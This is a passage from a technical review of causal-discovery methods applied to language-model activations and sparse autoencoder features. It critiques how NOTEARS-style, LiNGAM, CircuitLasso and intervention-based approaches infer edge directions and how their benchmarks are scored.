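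DirectLiNGAM assumes linear effects, independent non-Gaussian noise with non-zero variance, and no hidden common causes, but it does not assume faithfulness. An older version, ICA-LiNGAM, estimates all the noise terms together and then rearranges a matrix of weights to find the causal order. Shimizu and colleagues point out that this rearrangement depends on the scale of the variables and can give a wrong order in samples of practical size. DirectLiNGAM avoids this step, but its independence measure compares data points using a kernel of fixed width, so the variables should still be on a common scale before the test.

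In simulations with 100 variables, sparse graphs and 2,000 samples, the median error in DirectLiNGAM's weight matrix was 2.35, compared with 36.52 for ICA-LiNGAM. With 15 variables, a million samples and Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, Ng and colleagues measured an SHD of 1.0, compared with 15 for an empty graph. Gaussian noise removes the advantage. In the main linear benchmark by Yi and colleagues, DirectLiNGAM had an SHD of 19.6 on raw data and 21.8 on standardised data, close to the 20 for an empty graph.

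SAE features easily meet the non-Gaussianity requirement, since most of them are zero on most inputs. The independence requirement is much harder to meet. In the earlier example, where B = ReLU(A), the residual of B is a function of A, so the correct direction fails the test, and the reverse direction fails too. DirectLiNGAM still returns an order, because at each step it picks the variable that comes closest to independence, even if none comes close. The order alone therefore doesn't show whether a linear model fits.

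Shimizu and colleagues' method lets the user specify that one variable cannot affect another. An interpretability researcher could use this option to enforce the layer order, which would also reduce the number of tests. Computing time is still an obstacle. The simulations with 100 variables and 2,000 samples took a median of about 20 hours of processor time on a 2011 desktop computer, and this time rises at least with the cube of the number of variables.

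### A pattern that survives standardisation

After introducing varsortability, Reisach, Tami and colleagues found a second clue to causal order in simulated data, and standardising does not remove it. In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023), they regress each variable on all the others and record R², the share of its variance that the others explain. R²-sortability is the share of directed paths that run from a variable with a lower R² to one with a higher R². As with varsortability, 0.5 is chance level.

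R² and variance both tend to rise along a causal chain because variables inherit variance from their ancestors. As the inherited variance grows, a variable's own noise becomes a smaller share of the total. Reisach and colleagues prove that in a long chain the R² of the last variable approaches 1 if the average of log|w| over the edge weights is positive. For weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, the usual benchmark range, that average is about 0.16, so the condition holds. The later relations in such a chain become almost exact, which is when PC loses true edges.

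The R²-SortnRegress algorithm sorts the variables by R² and regresses each one on those before it. It was tested on standardised Gaussian data from graphs with 20 variables. In graphs with evenly distributed edges, it beat PC and matched or beat FGES when R²-sortability was close to 1. In graphs with a few highly connected variables, it beat both over most of the R²-sortability range. When Gaussian noise has unequal variances, there is no theoretical guarantee that the graph can be identified beyond its equivalence class, so the algorithm was exploiting a pattern in the simulated data. Any algorithm that scores well on standardised benchmarks may be doing the same without its designers' knowledge.

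The protein-signalling data mentioned earlier had an R²-sortability of 0.82, but sorting by R² did not help much. R²-SortnRegress had a mean SHD of 14.4 across resampled versions of the dataset, compared with 11.4 for PC, 12.8 for FGES and 17 for an empty graph. Its mean structural intervention distance was 48.1, compared with 53 for an empty graph.

There is little reason to expect R² to follow the order of computation in a network, because a feature's R² depends on which other features are in the table. If an SAE has two features for nearly the same concept, each explains most of the other's variance, and both have a high R² whether they are in layer 2 or layer 20. Removing one of them from the table could move the other from the end of the inferred order to the beginning, although the network has not changed.

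### Standardising inside the simulation

Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, propose a way to simulate data without either clue. Ordinary standardisation generates all the variables first and rescales them afterwards. An internally standardised model rescales each variable as soon as it is generated and uses the rescaled version to generate that variable's children. The variance a child inherits therefore doesn't grow with depth in the causal graph.

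The table compares the two procedures for a chain A → B → C in which both weights are 2 and every noise variance is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained by parents, standardised afterwards | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| R² given all other variables, standardised afterwards | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Share of variance explained by parents, standardised internally | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
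| R² given all other variables, standardised internally | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With ordinary standardisation, two of the three paths run towards a higher R², so R²-sortability is 2/3. With internal standardisation, one path runs upward, one runs downward and one is a tie, which gives 0.5. Ormaniec and colleagues prove that the share of variance explained by a variable's parents can't exceed

1 − σ²/(m²w² + σ²)

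where σ² is the noise variance, m the largest number of parents and w the largest absolute weight. The relations therefore never become exact, however deep the graph.

They also prove that ordinary standardisation can reveal edge directions that should be unidentifiable. Suppose a graph has no loops even when edge directions are ignored, all noise variances were equal before standardising, and every weight is larger than 1 in absolute value. Correlations then grow stronger downstream, and someone who knows these facts and the equivalence class can orient all but at most one edge in each undirected part of the graph. With internal standardisation, this knowledge does not help, because every graph in the class can produce the same Gaussian data with the same weights. The result does not extend to all graphs that have loops when edge directions are ignored.

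Ormaniec and colleagues then ran a range of algorithms on raw, standardised and internally standardised data. R²-SortnRegress lost accuracy on the internally standardised data, as expected. So did AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated datasets to predict their graphs, which suggests that it had learned to use the correlation pattern. PC and GES did better on the internally standardised data, especially in large graphs, apparently because the near-exact relations in ordinary standardised data had reduced their accuracy.

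NOTEARS did best on raw data. It also did better on internally standardised data than on ordinary standardised data, although neither has any varsortability. To find out why, the researchers built models that combined the noise variances of each kind of standardised data with the rising variances of raw data. NOTEARS was more accurate with the noise variances from internal standardisation, which are closer to equal. This supports Ng and colleagues' argument that unequal noise variances, as well as the loss of variance order, contribute to the collapse in accuracy after standardisation.

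Internal standardisation is a way to generate test data, and it does not make NOTEARS independent of units. It also does not describe a transformer, because layer normalisation rescales a whole activation vector on each input, whereas an internally standardised model rescales each variable separately using its variance over the dataset. Good results on these simulations would show that an algorithm can work without two known artefacts, but activations may contain others.

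### Why invariance is not enough

Rescaling a network's activations without changing its function does not change which units affect which. A graph that shows mechanism must therefore keep the same edges and edge directions after such a rescaling, though the edge weights may change.

However, an algorithm can easily pass this test even if the direction of its arrows has nothing to do with the network. For example, it could join every pair of features whose correlation exceeds 0.3 and point each arrow from the feature whose label comes first in the alphabet. Changing the units would not change its output.

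More careful methods can still fail in ways that are harder to notice. In the earlier example, two features in layers 3 and 9 both respond to the word "bank", but neither affects the other. If the table leaves out their common cause, PC and GES will join them with a false edge, which the layer order will direct from layer 3 to layer 9, and no rescaling will remove it.

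## Graphs whose directions were learned from activations

Most graphs of network activations take their edge directions from the order of the layers or from interventions. Relatively few researchers have let an algorithm choose the directions. Four projects do this in different ways, but only Causal Concept Graphs has published directions that a least-squares learner chose from a real language model's activations.

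### Building a Causal Concept Graph

Meherab and colleagues wanted to map how concepts interact while a model reasons. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates in its residual stream. They gave it 300 questions from each of the reasoning benchmarks ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA, recorded the residual stream at layer 12, and averaged it over the tokens in each question. They trained an SAE with 256 features on these averages, allowed 13 features to be active per question, and kept the 64 features that were active most often. This produced a table C for each dataset, with a row for each of the 300 questions and a column for each of the 64 features.

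The learned graph W minimises

‖C − CW‖² + 0.02‖W‖₁ + 0.05h(W)

Meherab and colleagues call this DAGMA-style learning, but h, which they use as a penalty with a fixed coefficient, is the matrix-exponential function from NOTEARS. The graphs have 226 edges for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA. The reported density of 5.5% to 6.3% is the number of edges divided by all 4,096 entries in W. Since a DAG with 64 variables can have at most 2,016 edges, the algorithm joined about 11% to 13% of the possible pairs.

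These graphs may contain loops, and so not be DAGs, unless an unreported final step deleted weak edges. Meherab and colleagues treat the final values of h, which were between 5.07 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.74 × 10⁻⁴, as zero. But a single pair of features with weights of 0.15 in both directions would give h ≈ 5.06 × 10⁻⁴, and NOTEARS solvers usually continue until h is thousands of times smaller.

The three graphs also look different. Meherab and colleagues suggest that the LogiQA graph resembles a chain because LogiQA questions require step-by-step deduction. However, their plot shows LogiQA prompt lengths near zero words, because the dataset keeps its passages in separate fields. If GPT-2 Medium received those prompts, the chain-like graph was learned from almost empty inputs.

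### What determines the arrows

Meherab and colleagues do not report standardising the features, or rescaling them and fitting the graph again. Their objective also uses the activations without subtracting the means, which changes the two-variable rule slightly. Leaving the penalties aside, the difference between the two directions is

score(X → Y) − score(Y → X) = s² × [mean(X²) − mean(Y²)]

where s² is mean(XY)² divided by mean(X²) × mean(Y²). The arrow therefore runs from the feature with the smaller mean square to the one with the larger.

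A feature's mean square depends on how often and how strongly it is active. Suppose feature G responds to legal text and has an activation of 1 on 40% of the questions. Feature S responds to court appeals and has an activation of 1 on a quarter of those, or 10% of all questions. Both are zero otherwise.

| | Score of G → S | Score of S → G | Preferred arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.475 | 0.400 | S → G |
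| Activations of S tripled | 1.075 | 1.200 | G → S |

In the original units, least squares gives an arrow from the rarer feature to the more common one. Tripling S's activations reverses the arrow, even though S is still active on the same questions. Subtracting the means first would not change either result.

Skipping that step can also create edges. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1 on an independent, random 20% of questions, and 0 on the rest. Their correlation is zero, but they are sometimes active together, so mean(XY) is 0.04, and a regression without an intercept gives a weight of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. The penalties might remove some of these edges, but including them reduces the fitting error.

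The units may also differ between features in this SAE. Its training loss includes an L1 penalty on the activations, but Meherab and colleagues mention normalising decoder vectors only for inactive features that they reset.

They conclude from their results that highly active features can be downstream of the "true drivers". A least-squares graph would tend to show this whatever the model does, because features with large activations usually have large mean squares, and the score favours arrows pointing towards such features. The graphs also cover a single layer, where the correct graph of the mechanism has no edges.

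### The Causal Fidelity Score

Meherab and colleagues introduced the Causal Fidelity Score (CFS) to test whether their graphs identify influential features. For each feature i, they find the downstream features j with W_ij > 0.01 and set i's activations to zero. They then average how much the predictions for those downstream features change.

The predictions come from the fitted matrix CW, not from GPT-2. Column j of CW is

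W_1j c_1 + W_2j c_2 + … + W_64,j c_64

where c_i is the column of activations for feature i. Setting c_i to zero removes one term, W_ij c_i, and leaves the rest alone. The measured effect on j is therefore

|W_ij| × ‖c_i‖₁

where ‖c_i‖₁ is the sum of feature i's absolute activations over the questions. This is a calculation from numbers the researchers already had, and it would come out the same if nobody ever ran GPT-2 again. It measures the graph against itself.

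The effect of feature i on feature j is measured in the units of j, the downstream feature. Doubling all values of c_i halves the matching weight and leaves the effect unchanged, but multiplying all values of c_j by 10 makes both the weight and the effect 10 times as large. A feature can therefore seem more influential just because the features it points to are recorded on a larger scale.

The score can't detect a wrong direction either. Someone could reverse every arrow in W, pick the features that now have the most outgoing edges, and calculate their effects the same way. The calculation wouldn't show which version matched the model. The score also leaves out negative weights, although features that compete for 13 places could easily have negative relations.

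Meherab and colleagues get the final number by pairing the 20 features with the most outgoing edges with 20 random features. They divide the effect of each high-edge feature by the effect of its random partner, then average the ratios. They raise any denominator below 0.001 to 0.001 and cap each ratio at 10.

| Way of choosing the first 20 features | Average CFS |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing edges in the learned graph | 5.65 |
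| Highest variance ("ROME-style") | 3.38 |
| Largest activations ("SAE-only") | 2.48 |
| Random | 1.03 |

These averages cover five random seeds on each of the three datasets. The differences in CFS between the learned graph and the alternatives are highly statistically significant, but that only means they are repeatable. Meherab and colleagues also call the graphs stable across seeds, but their figures for this cover only CFS and don't show whether the same edges or directions recur.

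The comparison favours the learned graph by design. A feature with no outgoing edges has an effect of zero. Choosing features by their number of outgoing edges avoids these features, but the other methods can select them. If the random feature in a pair has no outgoing edges, almost any connected feature gets the maximum ratio of 10.

If all features with outgoing edges have equal effects, we can't use the graph to identify the most influential one.

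| Share of features without outgoing edges | CFS when choosing by outgoing edges | CFS when choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 2.75 |

With half the features unconnected, the score is close to the reported 5.65. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the limit of 10 because the random features often have no outgoing edges. They therefore regard the reported score as a lower bound, but suggest that a cleaner version would draw random features only from those with outgoing edges. That version would give a score of 1 in the example above.

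The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If half the features were unconnected, choosing at random should score at least 2.75, but the reported score is 1.032 ± 0.034 on every dataset, although the three graphs differ. The researchers may have calculated this baseline differently.

The "ROME-style" baseline is also weaker than its name suggests because, as Meherab and colleagues note, it only ranks features by variance. ROME is a method for editing facts in language models. Its tracing step, which the baseline omits, corrupts a prompt, then restores individual activations during the forward pass to see which ones recover the answer. Least squares tends to put high-variance features late in the order, where they have few outgoing edges, so the variance ranking starts at a disadvantage.

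Removing the penalty on loops lowered the CFS to about 4.2. Meherab and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. A simpler explanation is that allowing edges in both directions leaves fewer features without outgoing edges, so fewer ratios reach 10.

Their other caveats include the linear model, the single layer and the use of only one language model. They recommend treating the graphs as partial evidence. Even that is too strong for the directions, since neither the fitting procedure nor the CFS compares them with anything GPT-2 does.

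### NOTEARS for attention heads

A circuit is a set of network components that together perform a task. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, part of an online collection of methods for testing circuits, describes how to look for one with NOTEARS. The researcher runs prompts through the model, records the activations of its attention heads and MLPs, and fits the usual least-squares objective with an L1 penalty. The researcher then compares the resulting weighted graph with a known circuit using SHD.

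The project's guide to the scores treats an SHD below 5 as a sign that passive observation has recovered the circuit. This threshold should depend on the size of the circuit. If the known circuit has four edges, an empty graph has an SHD of 4 and passes.

Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* makes a stronger claim about agreement. Its example is a circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have found that "S-inhibition" heads in this circuit feed into later "name mover" heads. If NOTEARS learns a graph with the same arrows, the guide describes this as observational confirmation of the circuit's connections.

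However, agreement on direction would be weak evidence. The name movers come later in the network, so the architecture already rules out arrows from them to the S-inhibition heads. Least squares could also get the direction right just because the later heads have more variance. The procedure does not standardise the data or forbid arrows from later layers to earlier ones. Forbidding those arrows would prevent many possible errors with no downside, but would leave the harder question of which edges exist.

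The existence of an edge would be more informative, but Mechanistic Validity warns that an edge may be only a predictive relationship that passes through the residual stream. The method also needs enough data. Its example command uses 40 prompts, whereas GPT-2 small has 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 MLPs). If the table included all of them and the fit had no penalty, 40 components would usually be enough to fit any other component perfectly, whether or not they influence it.

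The procedure also doesn't specify how to turn a head's output vector into a single number for its column of the table. The vector's length, one of its coordinates and its projection onto some direction could have different variances, and so produce different arrows.

Neither description includes results, and the script for a version based on the PC algorithm is still a placeholder. Mechanistic Validity advises researchers to treat a learned graph as a hypothesis and test it with interventions. It also interprets a high SHD in a graph with the right edges to mean that the directions are wrong. A poor choice of units would produce this pattern, so a natural next step would be to rescale the activations and run NOTEARS again.

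### Using time and non-Gaussian noise

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learn the features and the graph together. Their model treats the activation vector x_t at token t as a weighted sum of hidden features z_t:

x_t = Az_t
z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + … + B_Lz_{t−L} + Mz_t + ε_t

The B matrices describe how features at earlier tokens affect features at the current token, M describes effects between features at the same token, and ε_t is noise. Time order determines the direction of every edge in the B matrices, so only the directions in M need another source of information.

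The theorem behind the method sets every noise variance to 1. This is a choice of units, not the equal-variance assumption, because Song and colleagues' features are hidden and, like SAE features, have no fixed scale. Each feature can therefore be rescaled so that its noise variance is 1. Observed variables, by contrast, come in recorded units, which may or may not give equal noise variances.

Covariances alone would then determine the noise terms only up to a rotation. The theorem removes this ambiguity by requiring the noise terms to be independent and at most one of them to be Gaussian. This works for much the same reason that DirectLiNGAM can find a direction without comparing variances. The result is still fairly weak because, as Song and colleagues point out, each estimated feature could be a mixture of several true ones unless the B matrices or M have extra structure. If the fit also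 favours a sparse M, one sufficient condition on M is that every feature with same-token effects has at least one target that no other feature affects.

An earlier version of the study had a stronger theorem, adapted from work on nonlinear models. The final version shows that one of that theorem's conditions can't hold for a linear model with same-token edges. The replacement theorem requires at least as many activation coordinates as features. Song and colleagues meet this requirement when they use 768 features for a model with 768 coordinates, but the theorem doesn't cover their main examples, which use 3,072 features.

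The training procedure also departs from the theorem because its loss has no term that sets the noise variances to 1. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the absolute values of the estimated noise, and an L1 penalty on B and M. Training can lower the noise term by shrinking the features and enlarging A to match, and only a small weight decay discourages this. The size of an edge weight therefore depends partly on the scales that the two features happen to have after training.

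#### Directions within a token

Song and colleagues require M to be strictly lower triangular, which rules out loops. Since M_ij is the effect of feature j on feature i, the constraint allows arrows only from lower-numbered features to higher-numbered ones. Yet all eight same-token edges they list run the other way, including 2208 → 227, 1714 → 80 and 1582 → 363. Reading the rows of M as causes and the columns as effects would produce this reversal, so the published arrows may be backwards relative to the model's equations.

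Whichever reading is correct, the numbering determines the direction. The direction is not necessarily arbitrary, because the method learns the features at the same time as M, and training could in principle give causes lower numbers than their effects. One could check this by training the model several times from different starting weights and seeing whether the same concept is always the cause.

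This defence would not work for features whose numbering is already fixed. In another experiment, Song and colleagues took 2,034 features from an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B and learned only the relations between them. If they kept the triangular constraint, the order in which the SAE happened to list its features determined which way the arrows could point.

#### Synthetic and real results

In a test with three hidden variables, the method recovered the variables and both kinds of edges almost exactly. Song and colleagues then ran simulations with 128 to 1,024 variables and 50 million samples each. The recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. Of two earlier methods, one ran out of memory above 200 variables and the other failed beyond 16.

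These are good results for recovering variables at scale, but they are less informative about direction because the correlation measures the variables rather than the edges. The simulated data also matched the method's assumptions closely, with Laplace noise of equal size and a true M that was already lower triangular. A simulation with nonlinear relations and hidden causes would be more realistic.

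The next experiment used real text with known patterns. In legal documents, for example, "APPEALS" often comes before "AFFIRMED". Song and colleagues found the features for such a pair and divided the weight of the edge between them by the standard deviation of all the weights. They compared the result with a regression on ordinary SAE features.

| Text | Song and colleagues' method | Regression on SAE features |
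|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The new method makes the expected edge stand out more, but some of the difference may come from its sparsity penalty. If a penalty shrinks the other weights to a tenth of their size, this score rises about tenfold even when the weight of the expected edge stays the same.

For the main experiment, Song and colleagues learned their graph from 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and looked for effects spanning up to 20 tokens. The strongest published edges between tokens have weights of 0.99, 0.81 and 0.74. One runs from nationality adjectives, such as "Japanese", to the nouns that follow them. Edges within a token are weaker, with weights of 0.23, 0.16 and 0.02 in the main examples. They often join features with overlapping meanings, such as one for months and one for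 full dates.

Song and colleagues judge these edges by whether they make linguistic sense, and most do. This is evidence that the method finds regularities in text, but it doesn't show that one feature affects another inside Pythia. The documents already existed, so the word "AFFIRMED" would have appeared whatever the model computed at "APPEALS". An edge between tokens has the right direction in the sense that it goes from the earlier word to the later one, but all the features come from the same layer, so there may be no direct effect between them.

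Even so, the method avoids the main weakness of Causal Concept Graphs, because its theory does not rely on comparing variances in arbitrary units and time gives most of its edges a meaningful order. Edge directions within a token are the least well supported, because time order cannot help determine them.

### From broad features to specific ones

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses arrows for a different relation. Its Adaptive Graph SAE learns features and a graph together, with arrows from broad features to more specific ones. Several earlier SAE designs also do this but allow each feature only one parent, whereas the Adaptive Graph SAE allows none, one or several.

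To choose parents for a feature, the algorithm considers whole sets of candidates. A set must meet three main conditions:

- When the child is active, all its parents must usually be active too.
- The parents' combined contribution to the activation vector must resemble the child's, and must do so better than any smaller subset or any other set of the same size.
- Adding the child to the parents must improve the reconstruction of the activation vector.

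The algorithm then adds the best-matching sets one at a time and skips any that would create a loop. It repeats the whole process as the SAE's features change during training.

The first condition usually determines the arrow's direction. In the earlier example, the legal feature G is active whenever the appeals feature S is, but S is active on only a quarter of the questions that activate G. If their contributions are similar enough to meet the other conditions, the arrow runs from G to S. In the original units, least squares produced an arrow from S to G. The two algorithms could produce these opposite arrows from the same table because they use different criteria to choose the direction.

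Changing a feature's units does not affect these conditions, because it changes neither when the feature is active nor what it contributes to the reconstruction. The size of that contribution can still matter when two features are always active together, because the first condition then holds in both directions. The mismatch between their contributions is also the same in both directions, but the algorithm divides it by the size of the child's contribution, so it favors the feature with the larger contribution as the child. This resembles the least-squares rule, except that the size of a contribution to the residual stream is a real quantity that does not depend on the choice of units.

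Shen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. It recovered every parent set and rejected all 32 misleading alternatives. Two earlier methods that allow one parent per feature found only two of the eight single-parent sets. In this simulation, a child could be active only when all its parents were, which is close to the algorithm's first condition, so the result shows that the search works when features are organised this way.

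They also applied it to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 30,720 features, about 65% had no connections, 5,421 had one parent and 1,670 had several. One feature, for references to appellants in lawsuits, had three parents, which responded to appeals in court, forms of the word "appeal" and parties in a lawsuit. All three parents were active in 442 of the 484 cases where the child was active. The child was active in 442 of the 448 cases where all three parents were active, but for each parent taken separately, it was active in at most 38% of the cases where that parent was.

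On new data, 69.6% of the graph's sampled relations passed three checks: the relation remained predictive, the child added something its parents did not, and a language model that wasn't told which method had produced the relation rated it meaningful. The best alternative, an earlier design that allows one parent per feature, reached 51.1%. A graph that was built from an ordinary SAE after training and allowed several parents per feature reached 40.6%. This is strong evidence that the graph organises concepts well.

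None of these checks tests whether a parent causes its child to be active. The features again come from a single layer, so an arrow from "appeal" to "appellant" is best read as a statement about meaning. Shen and colleagues intervened on the model using features for the first letters of words. Removing the leading feature for a letter changed the model's output by 3.91 logits (units of the score a model gives each possible next token), compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. Adding it changed the output by 4.79 logits, compared with 4.22. These experiments show that individual features influence what the model writes, but they don't test the edges, which would require changing a parent and measuring its child.

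## Graphs checked against known circuits and interventions

CircuitLasso, the sparse regression that Yin and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small, sets the direction of every edge from the order of computation and uses the activations only to decide which edges exist. Its graph is among the few learned from activations that have been scored against a known answer.

### Regression in layer order

For each unit j, CircuitLasso chooses the weights that minimise

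‖x_j − Σ w_ij x_i‖² + λ Σ |w_ij|

where both sums run over the units i that the network computes before j. Within a layer, attention outputs come before MLP outputs. Edges that follow this order can't form a loop, so the method needs no acyclicity penalty. The problem becomes a set of Lasso regressions (least squares with an L1 penalty). These are convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as GOLEM-NV does.

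For the benchmark test, Yin and colleagues ran each transformer on ordinary prompts and corrupted versions of them, then averaged the activations over tokens. The table therefore reflects some deliberate changes to the input, but no direct changes to activations.

### Transformers with known circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built the test networks in *InterpBench* (2024). They started from short programs that a compiler called Tracr turns into transformer weights, which gives an exact circuit for each program. Compiled transformers look unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero, so the team trained new transformers to carry out the same computation with more natural weights.

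During training, they ran the compiled and new transformers on one input while replacing a component's activation with its value on another input. They penalised the new transformer if its output differed from the compiled one's after the matching replacement. That penalty still allowed components outside the circuit to influence the output, so they also penalised any change in output when they replaced the activation of one of those components. They trained the 16 main models until both requirements held on every validation example.

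The resulting circuits are good reference answers but may not be perfect. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, some components outside it did too. They note that this could mean the circuits are not entirely correct, but also that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

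A circuit can also leave out part of the mechanism. The training penalties concern only the output, so a component outside the circuit could still respond to an earlier one, as long as its response doesn't affect the output. The benchmark would count an edge between those two components as false, even though an intervention would confirm it.

### CircuitLasso's results

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two forms of edge attribution patching, EAP and EAP-ig, on the 16 main models and a transformer trained on indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. EAP uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. EAP-ig averages gradients at several points between the ordinary and corrupted values.

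| Method | Mean SHD, all 17 tasks | Mean SHD, 16 synthetic tasks | True edges found, synthetic tasks | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 43% | 16.3 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 50% | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 33% | 33.7 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | 0% | – |

CircuitLasso was nearly as accurate as EAP-ig. A nonlinear version had a slightly lower mean SHD (2.84) than the linear one but took 3.7 times as long.

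The empty graph does well because the synthetic circuits average only 3.3 edges, which gives it an SHD of about 3.3, compared with about 2.4 for CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso did worse than the empty graph in three of the 16 tasks and tied with it in two. Nine of the circuits have only two edges. CircuitLasso found one of the two edges in seven of these circuits and neither edge in the other two.

However, SHD is a harsh measure here because true edges are rare. The smallest InterpBench transformers used in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) have 110 possible edges, and an edge picked at random would be correct about 3% of the time in a typical small circuit. CircuitLasso missed more than half of the true edges, but about three quarters of the edges it returned were correct, so they contain information about the network. All its false edges came from two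 tasks.

Matching EAP-ig is a stronger result than beating EAP, because Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP-ig and ACDC, a slower method that intervenes on edges one by one. EAP did poorly, perhaps because these transformers have unusually small gradients. The ranking also changes on the name-completion task, where the averages in the table imply an SHD of about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for EAP.

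InterpBench has 86 models, but 48 of them have the same circuits as eight others, so Tan and colleagues excluded the 48. They trained a graph neural network on some of the remaining models and tested it on 16 others. Its median edge AUROC, the probability that a true edge gets a higher score than a false one, was 0.946.

That figure isn't comparable with an SHD. In a network with 110 possible edges and three true ones, an AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, about five false edges score higher than a true one. A graph of the three top-scoring edges could be entirely wrong.

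### Does the varsortability critique apply?

Yin and colleagues argue that it does not. NOTEARS can use variances to find the causal order, as Reisach and colleagues showed, but CircuitLasso takes the order from the architecture. This is a good answer for the direction of arrows, because a change of units cannot reverse an arrow whose direction is fixed in advance.

Units can still affect which edges exist, through the L1 penalty. Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling every predictor to the same length before fitting. They do not mention scaling the targets, which all share one λ in their objective. To show why this matters, the table gives the λ at which the edge A → B disappears for the earlier pair with B = 0.8A + N, using the NOTEARS convention for the squared error.

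| | A in recorded units | A standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A halved | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B halved | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With λ at 0.5, standardising A keeps the edge after A is halved, but not after B is halved. A single λ would therefore make it easier for later units to gain incoming edges in a network whose activation variances rise with depth. Standardising the targets as well would remove this dependence on their scale.

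After fitting, Yin and colleagues convert the coefficients back to the original units, so their ranking of edges depends on the scale of each feature's activations. For their main graph, they pick the most important features by absolute coefficient. In GPT-2 small, the feature for words ending in "-self" comes first, with a coefficient of 12.3, and the next four have coefficients between 10.5 and 10.9. Multiplying the "-self" feature's activations by 10 and dividing its decoder vector by 10 would reduce its coefficient to 1.23 and drop it out of the top five, without changing the language model's computation or the regression's predictions.

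Their alternative score for single prompts avoids this problem by multiplying the coefficient by the feature's activation. For the sentence "Kiss himself.", the "-self" feature has an average activation of 0.31, so its score is about 3.8 in either set of units. For a whole dataset, multiplying each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation would also avoid the problem.

### Edges that layer order can't correct

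Fixing the directions does not account for omitted common causes. The link between hunger and "-self" that Yin and colleagues judge spurious runs from feature 29041 in layer 11 to feature 20726 in layer 12. One of their example sentences, "He said that himself was hungry," suggests how the link could have arisen. The "-self" feature is active only on "himself", which comes before "hungry". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a feature that responds to "hungry" can't affect the "-self" feature in this sentence.

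Another of Yin and colleagues' edges runs from a layer 8 feature for eating and food to a layer 9 feature for hunger and thirst. They call this anti-causal from a human perspective, since people get hungry before they eat. The edge may still be correct, because edges in an activation graph describe the order of computation, and a network could well use words about food to compute a feature for hunger.

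Yin and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 small to test features, not edges. They ablated features in the model and found that their circuits explained its grammaticality judgements about as well as circuits from SHIFT, an intervention-based method. They removed edges only by setting coefficients to zero in the fitted regression. Like the Causal Fidelity Score, this measures an edge's importance within the learned graph, so it would not reveal that the hunger edge is spurious.

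The same limit applies to their most practical result. They used CircuitLasso to find gender-related features in a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies, then removed those features and retrained the classifier. With Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso reached 96.9% accuracy in 125 seconds, compared with 96.0% in 1,056 seconds for SHIFT. This is good evidence that sparse regression can find useful features quickly. However, the experiment used features from only one layer, so the result did not depend on any edge between features.

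### Graphs built from interventions

Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which start from a feature's effect on the model's output. For example, to find which features make a model prefer "is" after "The teacher" but "are" after "The teachers", a researcher runs the model on "The teacher", sets one feature to its value on "The teachers", and measures how much the model's preference between the two verbs changes.

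Running this experiment for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect as

(∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

where m is the preference between the two verbs, a_clean is the feature's activation on the original prompt, and a_patch is its activation on the other prompt. For greater accuracy, they average the gradient at ten points between the two values. They keep features and edges whose estimated effects exceed chosen thresholds.

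This estimate does not depend on a feature's units. Rescaling the feature multiplies the difference between the two activations and divides the gradient by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

Marks and colleagues then tested the selected features by replacing all the others with their averages. About 100 features preserved most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, and about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. These tests left out the first third of each circuit, because early features often respond to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences. The results show that the selected features matter for the task. They are weaker evidence about individual edges, since the test keeps or removes whole features.

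Researchers can also learn groups of features from correlations and test them afterwards. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups features that tend to be active together, sets a whole group to zero while the model runs, and measures the change in next-token predictions. Amplifying some groups also steered the model towards answers that matched them. These interventions are a sound test of a group's influence, but a group could pass even if every edge inside it were wrong.

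### Attribution graphs and the next layer's features

An attribution graph estimates how features affect one another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines a version in which each edge is the derivative of a later feature's encoder score with respect to an earlier feature's activation. Multiplying this derivative by a planned change in the earlier feature predicts the change in the later feature.

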